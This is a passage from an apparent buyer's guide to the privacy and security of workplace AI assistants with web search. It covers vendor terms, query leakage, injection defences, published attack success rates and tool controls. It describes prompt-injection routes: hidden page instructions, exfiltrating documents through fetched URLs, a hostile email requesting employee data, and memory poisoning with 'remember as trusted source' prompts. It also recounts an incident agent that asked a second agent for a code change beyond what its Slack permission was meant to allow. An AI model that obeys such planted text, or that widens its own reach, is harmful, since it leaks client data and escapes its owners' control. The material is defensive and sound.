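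Microsoft also sells access to the same search engine through other products, with different terms. In February 2026, it added promises about queries to the terms for Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio product terms update for Bing query data* (2026) says the promises cover users who sign in with a work account, so a company that puts an agent on its public website should not assume that they apply. In June, Microsoft added a clause that sets the same limit on its liability for breaking these promises as for breaking its commitments on Customer Data. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the software licensing consultancy SAMexpert, says the terms had previously stated no consequence. The new clause is in the Copilot Studio terms, so a Microsoft 365 Copilot customer should ask whether its own contract has an equivalent.

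Web IQ, a search service for companies that build their own assistants, gives the customer much more to do. Microsoft and the customer are independent controllers, and Microsoft may collect the end user's IP address along with the request. In its August edition, SAMexpert describes a hypothetical agent for a legal or procurement team that adds a client's name or a disputed contract term to a query to get more precise results. Although the agent may run in a region the company chose, the query leaves that region.

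Web IQ's terms also restrict the fourth routing decision. When the results support a model's answer, the customer must delete the search content as soon as the task is finished, so it cannot build its own cache. The customer must also report to Microsoft, within 15 minutes, which citations the user acted on. If the firm of 600 replaced its finished assistant with one built on Web IQ, it would have to make someone accountable for the deletion and the reporting.

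### Who chooses the search vendor

Microsoft is both the provider of Copilot and its search vendor, so it cannot blame an outside supplier for what happens at Bing. This should simplify accountability, although the contract complicates it somewhat by giving Microsoft one role when Copilot handles a query and a different role when Bing does.

ChatGPT Enterprise uses Bing and, for results such as weather, sports and finance, specialised data providers that OpenAI's help page does not name. These vendors receive no account, device or session identifiers and no IP address, though they may receive an approximate location that OpenAI derives from the IP address. OpenAI sends the requests on its own behalf, with nothing to connect them to a particular customer. This is good for privacy, but if a client's name ends up in a query, the customer probably can't ask Bing to find and delete its queries,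 because Bing can't tell which queries came from that customer. The customer can therefore usefully hold only OpenAI accountable.

OpenAI makes an exception for ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose workspaces use neither Bing nor the specialised providers, so it can route requests differently for customers with sensitive data. A law firm on the ordinary Enterprise plan may have equally sensitive files and should at least ask whether it can have the same arrangement. It should also ask about third-party GPTs (versions of ChatGPT built by outsiders), because the workspace's web search switch does not apply to them.

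Grafana Assistant, which helps engineers use Grafana's monitoring software, sends web searches to Tavily, another company. Grafana Labs' *Privacy and security* states that customers cannot choose which provider processes their requests. This may help a small firm, which has one vendor to review and does not have to select it. Since Grafana Labs chose Tavily, it should be accountable for Tavily's performance, and the customer should be accountable for deciding whether the arrangement is acceptable.

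The details still need careful reading. Grafana Labs lists "zero retention" for the companies that supply its chat models and "zero-day retention" for Tavily, which means that Tavily may keep search terms until the end of the day on which it processes them. Few customers would reject the product over such a short period, but this differs from the page's general promise that outside providers process prompts without storing them.

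Unique AI, a platform on which companies set up their own assistants, lets the customer choose the search engine. Unique AI's *Web Search* lists seven options, including Google, Bing, Brave and Tavily, and a customer can also connect its own search service. The customer is then accountable for choosing the engine and reviewing its terms. Unique AI remains accountable for how its software writes the query and for sending it only to the engine the customer selected.

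Unique AI is also unusually frank about the second routing decision. It warns that queries automatically use the surrounding conversation, which may include confidential or personal information from earlier messages, and advises users to avoid web search in such conversations. It offers two optional features that reduce the risk, both labeled experimental. One lets users review and edit a query before it is sent, and the other uses a language model to block queries that contain sensitive information. A warning does not make employees accountable for text that the software adds without showing them, so the customer's administrator should turn on query review at least for staff who handle client files.

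More choice also makes it easier to lose track of which search engine is in use. Unique AI's *Web Search Administration* mentions only Google's search service, which processes and stores requests globally, while the other page lists seven options. Either page may be right for a particular installation, so the customer has to find out which engine its assistant uses and record it.

| Product | Search vendor | Who chooses it | What the customer is accountable for |
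|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Bing | Microsoft | Accepting separate terms for queries |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Bing and specialised data providers | OpenAI | Accepting vendors it may not be able to name |
| Grafana Assistant | Tavily | Grafana Labs | Accepting or rejecting a fixed vendor |
| Unique AI | One of seven options, or the customer's own service | Customer | Choosing the engine, reviewing its terms and keeping a record |

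### Evidence to ask for before signing

A provider's general security brochure rarely covers web search, because it mostly describes what happens inside the provider's own systems. The customer should ask for each of the following in writing, for the exact product and plan it intends to buy.

- A list of subcontractors, which gives the name, purpose and location of every company that receives a query or fetches a page. The customer should check that the search vendor is on it. Providers often publish lists of subprocessors, companies that handle data on the customer's behalf, and a search vendor that acts as a controller may not appear there.
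- Retention periods, in hours or days, for the prompt, the query, the fetched page and the logs. Each may have a different period. Terms like "zero-day" need a definition.
- Limits on training, stated separately for prompts and queries. Microsoft's promise about foundation models would, on its own, leave a search engine free to learn from queries in other ways, which is why its separate promise not to improve Bing with them matters.
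- Test results that show how often confidential details from a prompt or document end up in a query. A general security assessment may not cover this. The one that Unique AI offers deals with prompt injection, endless loops, isolation of internal knowledge and runaway crawling. These are reasonable things to test, but a product could pass on all four and still put a client's name in a search.
- Notice of changes, with a minimum number of days' warning before the provider adds a search vendor, moves processing to another region or changes a default setting. The customer also needs time to switch the feature off before the change takes effect.
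- Query logs that contain the exact text sent, the time, the user and the prompt it came from. The provider should state how long it keeps them and whether the customer can export them.

A provider's notices may not cover every change to its terms. Microsoft publishes dated summaries of changes to its Product Terms and offers a feed that customers can subscribe to, which is a good model for other providers. But SAMexpert found several changes in June 2026 that were missing from the summary. For example, Microsoft had removed a paragraph that placed Copilot Studio under its copyright protection commitment, although the protection itself continued on another page. In the same update, it moved the terms for outside companies' models to a documentation page that it can revise without listing the change in its summaries. A customer should save a dated copy of every page it relies on and compare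 it with the current one at each review. For a small firm, this might take an hour every quarter.

The customer still has to do its own assessment after the provider has answered its questions. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) supplies a template, with baseline facts about the product, for the data protection impact assessment that European law requires before high-risk uses of personal data. Microsoft leaves the customer responsible for the assessment and for adapting the text to its own configuration. This division is fair because Microsoft can describe how Copilot writes queries but cannot know that 160 people at one firm will use it with client files open.

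A small customer may not get all six. Query logs are probably the most valuable, because they let the customer check for itself what the assistant sends out. They can't show what the search vendor does with a query afterwards, so retention should come next.

### Signs of poor routing in the logs

An employee can open the sources under an answer in Copilot Chat and see the exact words that Copilot sent to Bing, but only for 24 hours. Administrators can search the queries in Purview, Microsoft's compliance tool, where Parekh says that Copilot logs every query and an administrator can link it to the prompt and answer. Employees cannot see the queries from the Copilot pane inside Word or PowerPoint, where the open document may supply words for the query, so they have to rely on an administrator to notice a leak.

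Parekh advises customers to check a sample of interactions and decide in advance what happens when they find a problem. Suppose the 160 people who handle client files at the firm of 600 each make five searches per working day. That produces 4,000 queries a week, too many to read, but software can easily compare them with the firm's client list.

Suppose the comparison finds 80 queries with a client's name. Most are harmless, such as a search for a listed company's latest results. Twelve combine the name with something that isn't public, for instance a delayed refinancing. The head of IT reads the linked prompts and finds three causes:

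- In five cases, the employee typed only those few words and Copilot sent the short prompt whole. The compliance manager should change the guidance to staff.
- In four cases, the words came from a document open in Word. The firm should check why the document had no sensitivity label, and ask the provider why the query needed the detail.
- In three cases, the answer was already in the client's file, so the assistant had no reason to search. The provider is accountable for that decision, and the firm should send it the examples.

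A query about an internal decision, like the one about the Contoso product, is also a warning sign, because it suggests that the assistant cannot tell internal questions from public ones. Queries from a group that should have no web access mean a switch is not working. If queries suddenly stop appearing in the log while staff still receive answers with web links, either the logging has failed or the searches are taking a route the log does not cover.

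Matching names will miss some leaks. In the grocery chain example from *MosaicLeaks*, the leak came from combining a figure in one query with a subject in another, and neither would look alarming alone. Someone should therefore read a small random sample of complete sessions in order, as the search vendor could. The log also needs protection, because it shows what each employee was working on and contains the details the firm wants to keep private. Two or three people with access are enough for a firm of this size.

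Every query in the log has already reached the search vendor, and a single bad query sent for one of the 40 executives and finance staff could reveal a deal. The firm should therefore test the assistant before switching search on for them. An administrator can write 50 realistic prompts about invented companies, some with a confidential document open, and read every query the assistant sends.

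## Handling untrusted web content

The firm of 600 can test the queries its assistant sends and read them in a log, but it has far less control over the web content that comes back. When an employee asks about a supplier's terms, the provider's software fetches the supplier's page, processes it and passes it to the model within seconds, and nobody at the firm reads the page first. If someone has hidden instructions in the page, the firm depends on defences that the provider built.

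The provider therefore keeps most of this duty, as in the firm's matrix, because the customer can't retrain the model and usually can't see or adjust the filters.

### What the provider does with a page

Before the model reads any web page, the provider trains it to treat the page's text as data, so that it can mention an instruction from the page in its answer without following it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers use reinforcement learning to make security a priority in the model's reasoning. Some also teach the model an instruction hierarchy for resolving conflicts between the system prompt and text from users or third parties.

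OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. OpenAI uses the attacks this model finds to train the others to resist malicious instructions and still finish legitimate tasks. Finishing legitimate tasks matters as much as resisting attacks, since a model that rejected everything it read would be useless for research.

Once a page arrives, the provider's software removes code, menus and other clutter, and often cuts the page off at a set length. This mainly saves space, but it also removes some of the places where instructions can be hidden. Khodayari and colleagues found most injected instructions in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display. Cleaning probably catches many of those, but it misses an instruction in the middle of an ordinary paragraph.

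Some providers then mark which text came from the web, for instance by putting a special character between its words. This helps the model distinguish it from the user's text, but the model can still follow instructions in it.

Classifiers, models trained to recognise known attacks, add another check. They can examine the assistant's input, its output, or its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Attackers can rephrase an instruction until a classifier misses it, so providers have to keep updating their classifiers. Anthropic also monitors live traffic to block attacks and pays outsiders to attack its systems.

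### Lowering the odds and blocking an outcome

All of these defences lower the probability that an injection works. Other controls block a particular outcome regardless of the model's output. For example, some developers have built link checks that stop an agent from automatically fetching a web address that isn't already in a public index. If a hostile page causes the model to add a client's name to an address and try to load it, the check blocks the request because the new address isn't in the index.

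A customer should ask for different evidence about a classifier than about a link check. A provider can support a claim about a classifier only with a measured rate, which may change when attackers learn. It can support a claim about a link check by explaining the rule and showing that the software enforces it.

| Defence | Effect | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Lowers the odds | Instructions unlike those in training |
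| Cleaning and truncation | Lowers the odds | Instructions in the main text |
| Provenance marking | Lowers the odds | Marked text that the model obeys anyway |
| Classifiers | Lowers the odds | New wordings |
| Refusing PDFs and other file types | Blocks instructions in those files | Instructions on ordinary pages |
| Link checks | Blocks automatic visits to unindexed addresses | Data sent by another route, such as email |
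| CaMeL | Blocks actions that break its rules | False information in the answer |

The CaMeL design converts the user's request into code in a restricted language similar to Python. A custom interpreter runs the code, tracks where each piece of data came from, and enforces security rules.

Suppose the employee who compares a client's contract with a supplier's online terms also asks the assistant to email the comparison to a colleague. A system of this kind could turn the request into a short program that opens the contract, fetches the page, compares them and emails the result. The system sets the steps and the recipient from the request, before it reads the page. The page's text enters the program as a value labelled "from the web", and a rule can forbid any email whose recipient comes from such a value. Hidden text asking for the contract to go elsewhere would have no effect, even if a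 model that read it treated it as a genuine instruction.

CaMeL can't ensure the comparison is correct, because the program still has to use what the page contains. It also suits tasks with predictable steps better than open-ended research, where each page determines what to read next. Someone also has to write its rules, and strict ones will block some legitimate work. The Forum accepts that deterministic controls alone may not balance security and usefulness well, and suggests adding probabilistic ones such as classifiers. This seems right, provided that nobody relies on the classifiers to prevent the worst outcomes. Customers should also ask whether the product they are buying uses a design like CaMeL.

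### Attack success rates in 2026

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and safety test results. Several cards from 2026 give attack success rates for prompt injection, and the rates depend heavily on the surface, meaning the kind of environment the model works in.

Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, shows how widely attack success rates vary between types of agent. For an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface, VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For coding with a restricted set of tools, Superalign lists a rate of 0% after 200 attempts, with or without safeguards. A customer that read only the coding result and bought a browsing agent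 would have badly underestimated its risk.

Later models do much better. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's behaviour, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in coding, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them.

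OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections from OpenAI's automated attacker, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan's harder test used 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer use and other tools. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's score may not apply to the model a company's staff use. In October, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying customers, including those on Business and Enterprise plans, a different model, GPT-6 Sol. Sol scored 97.13% for indirect injection, according to 鲍's article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. If the tests were the same, Sol failed almost 14 times as often as Astra.

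| Model | Surface or test | Attempts and safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding with restricted tools | 200 attempts, off or on | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 attempt, off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 attempts, off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 attempts, on | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding | 200 adaptive attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
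| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect-injection test | Overall score | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan: coding, computer use and other tools | 15 attempts, on | 8.5% |

Both companies released newer models in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a section on prompt injection (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A customer should check which version its assistant runs and use the rates for that version.

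### Why the rates do not form a league table

The table doesn't show that Astra's 0.21% is better than Fable 5's 0.41%, because the companies attacked different surfaces with different attackers and counted success differently. A rate per attempt also differs from the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. If 0.41% were a rate per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time.

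OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach both to train Astra and to produce the 99.79% injection score, so the score may partly reflect Astra's familiarity with those attacks. For its separate tests of jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training. It describes no such separation for the injection score. Gray Swan's result is therefore better evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks, even though it looks worse.

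Even for a single model, results vary with the setting. GPT-5.6 Sol had an estimated failure rate of 27.0% over 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI also gave it a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of samples. Astra never followed them, though it interacted with the board in 27% of samples. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use.

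Tests also go out of date. OpenAI has dropped its older injection tests for connectors and for search and function-calling because recent models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. This is reasonable for a developer comparing models, but a customer buying an assistant with search and connectors no longer gets results from the tests that, by name, best match what it is buying. That customer should ask for a current test of search and connectors together.

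Anthropic acknowledged in April that the field had no rigorous, standard way to compare agents' resistance to prompt injection. Companies used their own methods, and nobody independently verified the results. External benchmarks such as Gray Swan's help, but they can differ in their scenarios and number of attempts. For now, the most useful comparison is between two versions of one provider's model on the same test.

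### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker can publish many pages or try many wordings, so a small chance of success per attempt can become a larger chance overall. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1-*p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1-(1-*p*)^*n*.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
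|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.21% | 2.1% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Here *n* is the number of injections that reach the model, which is far smaller than the number of searches because most pages contain none. The published rates also come from testers who were trying hard to succeed. To turn those rates into its own yearly risk, a firm would need to estimate how many serious attacks its assistant will face.

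Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the success rate. For Opus 4.6, with a 17.8% success rate per attempt, it predicts nearly 100% after 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and still close to zero for 100. The formula's prediction of about 10% for 100 attempts is again too high.

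The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If nine out of ten tasks resist every attack and the tenth fails 10% of the time, attacks succeed 1% of the time on average. After 100 attempts on each task, the formula predicts that attackers will have broken into 63% of the tasks, but they will almost certainly have broken into only the weak one, or about 10%. But a firm whose staff use the weak task every day is still almost certain to suffer a successful attack.

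The formula gives too low a number when attackers learn from their failures, because later attempts are then more likely to work than the first. Once someone finds wording that works on a model, they can also put it on many pages and reach every customer that uses the model. If twenty employees read the same hostile page, their results will tend to be the same, so they don't count as twenty independent tests. A provider may therefore go months without an incident and then have many in a week.

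### Testing Unique AI's "low" rating

Few vendors publish a risk assessment specifically for web search, so Unique AI's *Security Risk Assessment* is a useful example of what a customer might receive. It scores prompt injection at 3 out of 10, or "Low". Unique AI bases this score on a long series of processing steps and on the claim that a successful injection can at worst produce a degraded or misleading answer.

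The software converts each page to Markdown, a simple text format, and strips out scripts and navigation. It cuts the text to a configurable length and splits it into chunks, each labelled with the page's title and domain. A second model can summarize the page first, if the customer turns this on. In one search mode, another model evaluates results by title and short excerpt before the software fetches any pages. The software rejects PDFs, Office files, images and other non-text content.

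Refusing PDFs is a firm block on one route, although it also prevents the assistant from reading many official reports. Most of the other steps are weaker than they sound:

- Web content may fill up to 40% of the text the main model can take in. For a model that accepts 200,000 tokens, this leaves room for 80,000, or about 32 average pages. An injected instruction may need only 30 tokens.
- The summarizing model has to answer in a fixed format. This controls the shape of the summary, but a field meant for a summary can still contain an attacker's sentence.
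- Strict checks stop anyone from adding extra parameters when the model calls a tool. An attacker can do without extra parameters if the tool already accepts a web address.
- The judge that reads titles and excerpts will let through a hostile page with a relevant title and a normal excerpt.

Unique AI acknowledges that it has no dedicated firewall against prompt injection. It argues that the steps work well together, which may be true, but the assessment contains no attack success rate to support the rating.

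#### Is a misleading answer the worst case?

Unique AI's claim about the worst case is correct for the web search tool considered alone, which can't change data, run system commands or reach the company's internal services. But an injection acts on the main model, which reads the search results and has other tools.

According to the same assessment, the main model can use both web search and internal search while answering one question. Unique AI keeps the two tools' code separate, so web search can't query the company's documents. But the results from both tools enter the same conversation, where the model reads them together. In two of the three search modes, the model can also give the software any web address to fetch.

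These features could let an attacker steal data. A hostile page could lead the model to search internal documents and then request a web address that contains some of what it found. The attack wouldn't require running a command or changing a file, and limiting the software to one page per request wouldn't prevent it, because one request is enough. Unique AI says the main model can only produce text, but a request to use a tool is also text, and the software carries it out.

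Unique AI's limit on repeated tool use still lets the model search or fetch after it reads a hostile page. The model gets five rounds by default, and the software removes its tools only in the last, so a model that reads a hostile page in the first round can use them in the next three.

The assessment discusses the danger of letting the model choose addresses, but mainly because the model might reach machines inside the company's own network (server-side request forgery). Unique AI recommends adding internal addresses to a list of blocked sites and restricting outbound traffic at the network level. By default, the list blocks only addresses that end in ".pdf". Adding internal addresses would protect the internal network but would not stop requests to an attacker's public website. Limiting outbound traffic to approved sites would stop those requests.

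An attack might still fail, because the model might ignore the page, or the customer may have turned off internal search or routed traffic through a strict proxy. But a company that reads "text output only" could reasonably conclude that its documents are safe from web injection, which the design doesn't justify. "Low" is a fair rating for web search with no access to internal documents. When internal search is on and the model can freely choose which addresses to visit, Unique AI should rate the combination separately, and the customer should treat data theft as possible until it has tested its own restrictions.

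Even a misleading answer can have serious consequences. If an employee who handles client files relies on a false summary of a supplier's liability terms, the client may sign a bad contract.

#### Do many sources dilute one hostile page?

Unique AI also argues that a hostile page has limited influence because it is only one source among many, and that an attacker would have to compromise several relevant pages to have a meaningful effect.

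This is plausible for facts. If nine pages give one price and a tenth gives another, the model has good reason to doubt the tenth. But harmless pages rarely contain anything that contradicts an instruction. Nine ordinary supplier pages don't contain an instruction to keep a client's contract private, so the model might follow the one page that does mention the contract.

Reading more pages also raises the chance of encountering a malicious one. If one page in 100,000 contains an injection, an assistant that reads 20 pages is about 20 times as likely to encounter one as an assistant that reads a single page. Reading 20 pages therefore reduces the total risk only if the other pages dilute each injection enough to make it less than one-twentieth as likely to work. This may happen, but Unique AI reports no measurement of it.

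Many questions don't produce a variety of independent sources. A search for one supplier's terms may return several pages from that supplier's website, and a long hostile page can supply several chunks. When the model fetches a single address, there may be no other content to dilute an injected instruction. A customer could ask Unique AI to test the same harmless injected instruction alone, among five other pages and among 20. If the success rate fell sharply each time, the claim about dilution would deserve some weight.

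### Recommendations planted in memory

Some assistants save facts about a user and apply them in later conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to use this memory for advertising, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Its researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, one of which sold security products. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

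The companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the instruction the user expects, to summarize the page, and another to remember the company as a trusted source. In the most aggressive cases, it also contains complete marketing copy. Website owners can easily add such a button with ready-made tools.

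Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks one of these buttons on a blog post and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant strongly recommends the company from the blog, and the finance chief commits millions to a contract. Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many changed an assistant's memory or anyone's decision. It also found that effectiveness varied by product and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot. The study does show that ordinary businesses are willing to try this, which is worrying because it costs them almost nothing.

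Defences that separate web content from the user's instructions may do little against a link that submits a prompt, because the planted text arrives as the user's own prompt. Provenance tracking would have to record that the prompt came from a link. The provider is therefore accountable for deciding whether a link may submit a prompt without the user's approval and whether such a prompt may write to memory. It could, for example, show the user the exact sentence before saving it to memory.

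The customer can reduce the remaining risk by turning memory off where it isn't needed. Users of Microsoft 365 Copilot can also view and delete saved memories. Microsoft advises security teams to search emails, Teams messages and clicked links for URLs that open an assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This search costs little if a firm already has the right security tools, but it will miss links that use different words.

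Checking the assistant's saved memories and consulting an independent source would be more reliable than Microsoft's suggestion that users ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. An assistant that has stored a company as trustworthy may give convincing reasons for recommending it.

### What remains for the customer

The firm's own duties are to decide which pages to allow, deal with the problems it notices, and test the assistant before and after giving it to staff.

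Some products can limit the assistant to a list of approved websites. An approved list protects better than a list of blocked sites, because an attacker can register a new domain faster than anyone can block it. The firm could let its 160 client-file users search only regulators, courts, company registers and a few paid databases. They would lose some useful results, and the head of IT would need a quick way to add sites. Even approved sites can carry hostile text in comments or forums, as Microsoft points out, so the list should approve only specific sections of a site if the product allows it.

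Employees can report strange behaviour, such as an answer that suddenly promotes a product or an assistant that opens a file unrelated to the question, but they shouldn't have to decide whether it was an attack. The report should include the time, the question, the answer and its sources. Someone in IT should save a copy of the page immediately because its owner may change it. The provider then needs to investigate whether the model followed an instruction on the page. Unless the contract names a contact and sets a response time, the firm may have nobody to send the evidence to.

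Acceptance tests show whether the assistant works as agreed in the firm's own setup. With the provider's permission, the firm can publish a test page containing a harmless instruction, such as one telling the assistant to include an unusual word in its answer. The firm can then ask the assistant ordinary questions about the page. It should repeat the test for search, page fetching and any browsing agent, using invented documents.

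A small test can't confirm that attacks very rarely succeed. If the assistant resists all 50 attempts in a test, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level and assuming independent attempts. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 attempts without a failure, and checking a figure like Astra's 0.21% would take more than 1,400. Most firms should leave that work to the provider and outside testers.

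The firm can learn more from testing controls that block an outcome. If the assistant can open a site that isn't on the approved list, one attempt is enough to show that the control has failed. A few attempts through each available tool will reveal many configuration mistakes that thousands of tests in a provider's laboratory would miss.

The firm should repeat these tests whenever the provider changes the model, because a newer version may be less resistant in some respects. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reports that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after seeing their jailbreak resistance decline. Jailbreaks and indirect injections are different attacks, but a firm that tested GPT-6 in October has no good reason to assume that its results hold for GPT-6.2.

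## Limiting the assistant's tools and actions

A hostile page that gets past the provider's defences can only make the assistant do what its tools allow. In the matrix for the firm of 600, the head of IT is accountable for tool scoping, but can only use the settings that the provider has built.

Customers cannot always limit what an assistant does. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators can decide who uses some ChatGPT apps but not which actions those apps may take. A customer that wants such an app to read but never write must either turn it off or accept that it may write. The head of IT can fairly be held accountable for that choice, but not for the lack of a setting that restricts the app's actions.

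### Marking every action

1. List every tool, and every action within it. An email connector is several items, because reading, drafting, sending and deleting carry different risks. The list should also include things that few people think of as tools, such as loading an image or offering the user a link.
2. Mark each action as reading private data, reading untrusted content or sending outward. Reading email gets two marks, because the inbox is private and any stranger can write to it. In 2025, outside researchers showed OpenAI an email, dressed up as a note about restructuring, that told the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. OpenAI says the attack worked half the time in testing when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.
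3. Find the combinations that complete the lethal trifecta. This means looking at everything available in one session, including tools from different suppliers. A single connector can be enough. Willison describes one for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public comments, open private code and publish proposed changes.
4. Break each combination. Removing an action is the most reliable way. Separating the sessions keeps both uses but makes some tasks slower. Requiring approval keeps the most convenience and depends on a person paying attention.

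Some products allow finer limits than turning a tool on or off. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes limits on the tool, on the individual call, on the call's details (such as the recipient or the amount) and on how much data it returns. For example, permission to send email could be limited to emailing colleagues, which removes most of the danger and keeps much of the usefulness. The paper also recommends measuring wrongly refused requests and the burden on users, as well as the attacks stopped, which is sensible because staff who can't get their work done will find another assistant.

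A mark can become wrong even if nobody changes a setting. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), a guide for security chiefs by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent that helped with the company's technical emergencies. It could read logs, post in the chat program Slack and draft a report. In November 2025, Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause of a fault before any human arrived. It then messaged a second agent, which could write code, to ask for a fix.

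A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so no harm came of it. But permission to post in Slack had also allowed requests for code changes. Clinton concludes that limits should not depend on what today's model seems able to do. For the firm, this means marking each action on its list according to which people or systems can read its output.

### Five controls and who sets them

Clinton states each control as a requirement for any agent, then describes how Anthropic enforces it in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Five of the controls concern tools and actions.

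| Control | What the provider must supply | What the customer must configure |
|---|---|---|
| Connector allowlist | Switches for the whole organisation and for each role | Which systems the assistant may reach |
| Per-action permissions | A separate switch for each action, such as draft, send or delete | Which actions to block, allow or put behind approval |
| Credentials outside the sandbox | A proxy that adds the access key after a request leaves the sandbox | Little in a finished product, beyond keeping passwords out of files the assistant reads |
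| Egress allowlist | A proxy that the sandbox can't bypass or reconfigure | The list of permitted domains |
| Off switch | One control that also stops active sessions | Who may use it, and when |

Anthropic's training course for administrators explains that before a member can use a connector, an owner of the organisation's account must enable it for the organisation and for the member's role, and the member must normally connect their own account. Claude then inherits that member's permissions in the connected system. If the firm's document store lets everyone read the payroll folder, Claude can read it for any of them, and the provider can't correct those permissions.

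Per-action permissions let the customer keep a connector but remove its most dangerous action. If a company's greatest fear is that the agent will delete a database, Clinton advises removing the delete action from the agent's tool list. This works only if the agent has no other tool that can delete the database. Clinton warns that an agent with access to an engineer's browser or command line could still do it.

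Keeping credentials outside the sandbox prevents a hijacked agent from stealing the key to the firm's email. The agent can still misuse the email, because the proxy adds the key to any request the connector allows. Customers sometimes mistakenly treat this control as a substitute for per-action permissions.

The off switch in Cowork disables connectors for every user at once, including in active sessions. Administrators can also cut off one group, or only the write actions of one connector. Web search has its own switch. Changes to the network allowlist take effect only in new sessions, so tightening the list during an attack won't stop the session under attack.

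#### An email assistant that can't send

Clinton recommends letting an assistant that handles email and reads web results create drafts, but never send them to outsiders without human review. The assistant can still read the inbox and the web, so the first two parts of the trifecta remain. But because it can't send the email on its own, an injected instruction to email a client's contract to a stranger produces only a draft.

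Most employees would notice that draft, but they might miss an extra name in the copy line or a changed digit in a supplier's bank account number. They also need to be sure the assistant can't send information out any other way. A browsing agent signed in to the employee's webmail could press the send button itself, and a tool that fetches live pages could leak part of the contract by putting it in a web address.

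### The limits of an egress allowlist

Clinton calls egress allowlisting the strongest control against prompt injection. The reasoning is good because a hijacked agent still has to get the data out, and it can't if it can reach only sites the customer chose. Clinton says that in Cowork's remote sessions, all traffic leaving the sandbox goes through a proxy that enforces the list.

The network permissions cover only traffic leaving the sandbox. According to Anthropic's help page for Cowork administrators, they don't apply to web search, web fetching or connectors, including the one that controls the Chrome browser. These tools don't send their traffic through the sandbox. A company could therefore allow only three domains and still have an assistant that reads the open web and sends email.

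Anthropic does limit web fetching in another way, by allowing only search results and addresses that the user has shared. This would normally block an attacker's address with a client's name added to the end. The limit is useful, but it belongs in the provider's row of the matrix because Anthropic built it and the customer can't see or adjust it.

What the allowlist covers also depends on the deployment. Anthropic says that when companies run Claude's desktop app through their own gateway, the allowlist covers web fetching but not searches that run on the provider's systems. Two customers could therefore tell an auditor that they have an egress allowlist and mean different things. The customer should ask the provider for a list of every tool whose traffic bypasses the allowlist, and set a separate control for each.

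### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that closes many of the outward paths at once. OpenAI introduced it for business plans in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says it is meant for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists what the setting changes.

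| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached content only |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web |
| Deep research (long, multi-source reports) | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space | Users can't give it network access |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off |

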